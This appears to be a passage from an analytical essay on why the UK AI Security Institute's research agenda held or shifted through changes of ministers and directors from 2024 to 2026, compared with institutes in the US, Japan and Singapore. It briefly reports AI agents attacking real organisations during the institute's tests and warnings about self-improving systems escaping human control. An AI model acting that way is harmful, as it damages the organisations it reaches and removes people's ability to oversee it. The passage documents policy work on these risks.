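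How far this moved the institute towards catastrophic risk depends on how the money and staff would otherwise have been used. OpenAI gave its £5.6 million specifically for alignment, so that money was never available for research on discrimination. But ministers could have spent the government's part of the fund and the money for the researchers' salaries on another subject if staff had proposed one.

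## What happened when ministers or leaders changed, and in other countries

The institute's priorities should have changed with a change of ministers if ministers set them, but lasted until the leading researchers left if recruits did. The institute has gone through both kinds of change since 2024, often at the same time.

| Date | Change of ministers | Change of leaders |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Labour replaces the Conservatives, and Peter Kyle becomes technology secretary | None at the top |
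| August and September 2025 | Liz Kendall replaces Kyle, and Kanishka Narayan becomes AI minister | Adam Beaumont replaces Oliver Ilott as director; Jade Leung also becomes the prime minister's AI adviser |
| May to September 2026 | Andy Burnham replaces Keir Starmer as prime minister | Geoffrey Irving and Beaumont leave; Henry de Zoete becomes director; Leung becomes vice-chair |

Only in July 2024 did the ministers change while the leaders stayed, so that is the cleanest test of the three.

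### Labour replaces the Conservatives

Eight months after the election, AISI still listed six leaders who had all arrived under Rishi Sunak. They were director Ilott, chair Ian Hogarth, chief technology officer Leung, and research directors Irving, Yarin Gal and Chris Summerfield.

Most of the agenda also stayed the same. Cyber misuse, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous systems and safeguards were on the institute's list under the Conservatives and stayed on it under Labour. The institute announced its systemic safety grants before the election, and they opened for bids after it. Kyle added a team on crime and formally removed bias from the agenda. Work on alignment also grew in his time, but staff had started it themselves.

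This continuity counts against the simplest explanation based on ministers, that the agenda changes with whoever is in office. But Labour ministers may have kept the agenda because they agreed with it, since few politicians of any party would want to stop testing whether chatbots help terrorists.

The government's wider AI policy did change, which makes the continuity at the institute more informative. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* cited TechCrunch's observation that the government's January 2025 plan, which relied heavily on AI, never used the words "harm", "safety" or "threat". Ministers with that outlook could have turned the institute into an agency for promoting AI, but they left its main research teams in place. Both the recruitment explanation and the third explanation, that the nature of the work set the agenda, predicted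 this stability, so the change of government isn't evidence for one over the other.

### The criminal misuse team

Kyle announced the criminal misuse team and the institute's new name in February 2025. The team was to work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, on crimes that involve AI. According to Thian's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, one of the team's aims was to find ways to stop abusers using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The government was also moving that year to outlaw AI tools designed for this purpose, so the team fitted the government's programme on crime.

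The team working on fraud and child sexual abuse is the clearest case of ministers adding a subject. Sunak had mentioned these crimes in 2023, but the team was created under Labour, with a Home Office partnership. Nothing in the known backgrounds of the institute's leaders points towards it, and the AI safety community had never made these crimes a main concern. The change fits the ministerial explanation, under which new ministers would bring new priorities.

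The team also fits the third explanation, since its work depends on police knowledge and researchers outside law enforcement can rarely handle images of child abuse legally. But the institute had the same advantage in 2023, when it had no such team, so the advantage alone cannot explain why the team was set up when it was.

Only two of the institute's posts in 2025 covered the new subject, though there may be much more work on it, since police research often has to stay secret. Kyle could add a subject by announcing one, but this had little visible effect on the rest of the programme. The institute did not visibly cut its work on autonomous systems or alignment to make room.

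### A director from GCHQ

In August 2025 the department promoted Ilott to interim director general for AI, and Beaumont took over the institute the next month. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Beaumont had worked in government since 2007. His government biography, *Adam Beaumont*, says he had been chief AI officer at GCHQ and had helped lead the response to major terrorist incidents. He had also run an AI research laboratory.

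His appointment tests whether leaders' backgrounds steer the institute, as the recruitment explanation assumes. If they do, a director from an intelligence agency should have moved it towards national security and away from more speculative dangers. Observers expected this shift. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, described the appointment as a step towards security and defence "and away from safety". Transformer wrote that it appeared to cement the institute's focus on national security.

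The expectation was partly right. Cyber posts became much more common in 2026, although most of that growth came after Anthropic's Mythos Preview and other new models had proved much better at hacking. The institute would probably have reported those results under any director. Research that had little to do with Beaumont's old job also continued. The alignment fund kept growing, and the human influence team published new studies. In May 2026 Beaumont told The New York Times that a major fear was the technology's mimicry of human behaviour.

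Whatever Beaumont wanted, changing the agenda was harder for him because he was only the interim director and his predecessor, Ilott, was above him. Ilott's government biography, *Ollie Ilott*, lists the institute among the responsibilities of his new post. The case therefore shows only that one director's background did not redirect the institute in under a year, not that leaders' backgrounds don't matter.

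The ministerial reshuffle that September had no obvious effect either. Kendall replaced Kyle, and Narayan became the minister responsible for the institute, but unlike Kyle, neither publicly added a research area. They served in the same Labour government as Kyle, so the ministerial explanation did not clearly predict a change. In April 2026 Kendall was still promoting the institute's tests of advanced models and said many countries wanted to learn from them, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

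### Leung's two jobs

Leung became the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025 while remaining chief technology officer. Markson reported that she divided her time between the institute and Downing Street and reported directly to Starmer and the technology secretary. Because of this dual role, evidence from the following year can't show whether ministers or staff set the institute's focus. If Starmer had asked the institute for more research on loss of control, it would have looked to outsiders like a ministerial decision, but the idea might have come from Leung. She could also have brought his wishes back to the institute, and the resulting work would have looked like the staff's choice.

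Much of her work as adviser was on other subjects. When she gave up both full-time jobs in September 2026, Narayan thanked her for an AI agreement with Ukraine and for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas set aside by the government for data centres. The Cabinet Office said she was stepping back because of personal circumstances. She still advises the government as vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the new AI Taskforce, and she has a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Recruits can therefore still reach ministers through her, but in a more limited way.

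### After Irving

In May 2026 Irving announced that he was leaving, and some of the alignment team left too. If recruitment explains the agenda, the agenda should then have changed, at least in the areas these researchers had built up.

The institute was already dividing control over its work more formally. The AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, a job advertisement from June 2026, describes a director and a chief research officer leading it as equals. The director is responsible for policy, national security and operations, and the chief research officer for scientific direction. The advertisement does not name the chief research officer. It gives the total staff as about 200, twice the figure reporters gave a month earlier.

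De Zoete became director in August, Burnikell became chief strategy officer and Beaumont returned to GCHQ, as UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported. De Zoete's background is in politics and business. According to Trendall's *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (2026), he had advised the Conservative education secretary Michael Gove and directed Vote Leave's digital campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. He later sold a company that switched households to cheaper energy deals. Labour brought him back into government in March 2026 as an adviser on AI and investment.

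He also helped create the institute. His government biography, *Henry De Zoete*, says that as Sunak's adviser he led the government's AI strategy, including the establishment of the institute and the Bletchley summit. If the agenda stays the same under him, the reason could be that recruits made it durable or that one of its original political designers is now in charge. His appointment is therefore a weaker test of the two explanations than an outsider's would have been.

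The AI Security Institute's broad subjects have not changed so far. In October it still named safeguards, alignment and control as the solutions it was working on. Its job board that month listed eight openings, including posts in cyber and autonomous systems, chemistry and biology, human influence, alignment and red-teaming. One was a call for expressions of interest in a research director role, so the new research leadership was still incomplete.

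The content of the alignment work may be changing, though. The open alignment post was for someone to lead work on risks from AI agents, while Irving's team had concentrated on mathematical theories of debate. The institute also doubted that it would run another round of alignment grants like the first in 2026. Both facts fit the prediction that priorities change when the people behind them leave. But one vacancy is weak evidence, and AI agents had just attacked real organisations during the institute's tests, which would have given any research director a reason to study them. A few months is also too short a time to judge, because staff continue projects that former colleagues started.

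### Burnham and the institute's letter

When Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, he kept Narayan as AI minister and promoted him to the Cabinet, according to ETV Bharat's *UK PM Burnham Promotes British Indian AI Minister to Cabinet Post* (2026). Narayan had been responsible for the institute since September 2025, so Burnham's arrival made less difference to it than the change of department suggests.

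The Financial Times, as quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, wrote that AI had seemed "largely peripheral" for the new prime minister when he took office. He then adopted the institute's concern about loss of control. If the institute's interest in the subject had depended on the prime minister, it should have weakened.

On 29 November, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) briefed him on the growing risks from AI. According to The Straits Times, the letter said that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that this had brought systems that improve themselves without people "a lot closer in recent months". It also said that nobody had reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The next day Burnham quoted the letter to MPs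 and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. 10 Downing Street said he would seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and that the institute would publish details of new safety standards.

Here the institute influenced the prime minister, though the letter was not the only cause. In The Week's summary, the journalist Tom Ough also credits the cyber attack on the work and pensions ministry with getting Burnham's attention. Burnham had spoken to the leaders of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter's date. His AI minister, Narayan, was also already worried. According to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*, Narayan had spoken in October of "the age of superintelligence" and said that machines must leave people in charge.

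The letter's signatories do not fit the recruitment explanation well. Loss of control is the danger most closely associated with the AI safety community, yet a former political adviser and a career civil servant signed the warning. Neither man's biography mentions a job at an AI company. Burnikell gained his experience of AI safety work in government, as the Taskforce's head of safety and later as leader of the institute's research teams. The two men may have relied on colleagues from AI companies or the AI safety community, in which case the recruits' influence had spread to their managers. Or the recent incidents and test results may have convinced the two men without any earlier commitment to the subject.

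### The American institute

Other countries' institutes could help show whether different staff would have chosen different risks. A 2024 study of the first institutes by Araujo and colleagues compared those in Britain, the United States and Japan, which were all technical government bodies without regulatory powers. Singapore set up a similar body the same year. The institutes differ in their leaders' backgrounds and in which part of government they belong to.

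| Country | Where the institute sits | Early leaders | Main risks or subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | A central government ministry | AI companies, universities, investment and the civil service | Weapons, hacking, loss of control, human influence |
| United States | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | The White House, NIST, universities and AI safety research | Hacking and weapons |
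| Japan | A government agency for information technology | Industry | Security and misuse, misinformation, fairness, privacy |
| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | University computer science | Testing methods, safe model design, trustworthy content |

The American institute's staff most resembled Britain's. BABL AI's *New Leadership Team Announced for U.S. AI Safety Institute* lists Elizabeth Kelly as director, Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer and Paul Christiano as head of AI safety. Christiano had also advised the British Taskforce. But the American team also included Rob Reich, a political philosopher, and Mark Latonero, a specialist in technology and human rights. The institute's work included national security tests of frontier models. Because the two institutes shared an adviser and a type of recruit, their agreement about risks in 2024 is weak evidence of whether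 recruits caused it.

Kelly resigned after Donald Trump took office in January 2025. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on risks such as cyber attacks, biosecurity and chemical weapons. A later director, Chris Fall, came from posts in the Energy Department and the White House science office. He resigned in July 2026 after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily. SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* still described the centre as testing whether models can carry out offensive hacking or help with weapons.

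The priority on weapons and hacking therefore continued under a new government that disliked the language of AI safety, and under leaders with no evident links to the AI safety community. The third explanation predicted this best, because NIST's position and its national security partners had not changed. The ministerial explanation also fits, since the new administration explicitly asked for this work. The recruitment explanation fits less well. At most, people like Christiano may have helped start work that others then found reasons to continue.

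Loss of control may be different, because SC Media does not mention it among the American centre's tasks, although a short news item could easily leave it out. If the Americans did give it less attention after 2025 while the British expanded their work on it, then a laboratory probably studies weapons because its job is national security, while its research on loss of control depends more on who works there and whom they persuade.

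### Japan, Singapore and British influence

Japan's and Singapore's institutes had leaders from outside the AI safety community. Akiko Murakami, the first director in Japan, had worked on language technology at IBM and then managed data at an insurance company. Lam Kwok Yan, who leads Singapore's institute, is a computer scientist specialising in security and privacy.

Their institutes also took a broader view of safety. The Japanese institute's 2024 guide to testing AI systems listed fairness and privacy alongside security, misinformation and misuse. In the 2025 international exercise on AI agents, Singapore's institute led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while Britain's led the part on cyber attacks. Singapore's media and technology regulator had also worked with Humane Intelligence, Rumman Chowdhury's organisation, to test chatbots for cultural stereotypes in several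 Asian languages. Chowdhury had left the British institute less than a year before that work.

These examples count against a strong version of the third explanation, in which any government institute would end up studying mostly weapons and hacking. They fit the recruitment explanation, but the countries also differ in other ways. Neither Japan nor Singapore had Britain's early agreements with American AI companies, so their institutes had less reason to specialise in testing unreleased models. Singapore's government also had a national interest in how chatbots treat several languages and ethnic groups. Different ministers and tasks could have produced the same broader agendas whatever the staff's backgrounds.

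British influence complicates the comparison further. Leung visited Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own AI security centre in 2026, according to The New York Times. THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK’s AISI, Elected as Next Chair* reported in July 2025 that Ilott had been chosen to chair the institutes' international network. Britain had also signed an agreement with Singapore on research and safety testing, and another with the United States that included staff exchanges. If another institute works on hacking because the British recommended it, its similarity to the UK institute is not independent evidence that the work itself requires that focus.

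Influence between institutes should make them more alike, so it makes their similarities much harder to interpret than their differences. Singapore and Japan kept fairness or privacy in their work despite their contact with Britain. A government institute could therefore cooperate closely with the British one without copying its priorities, and treat present-day harms as part of AI safety.
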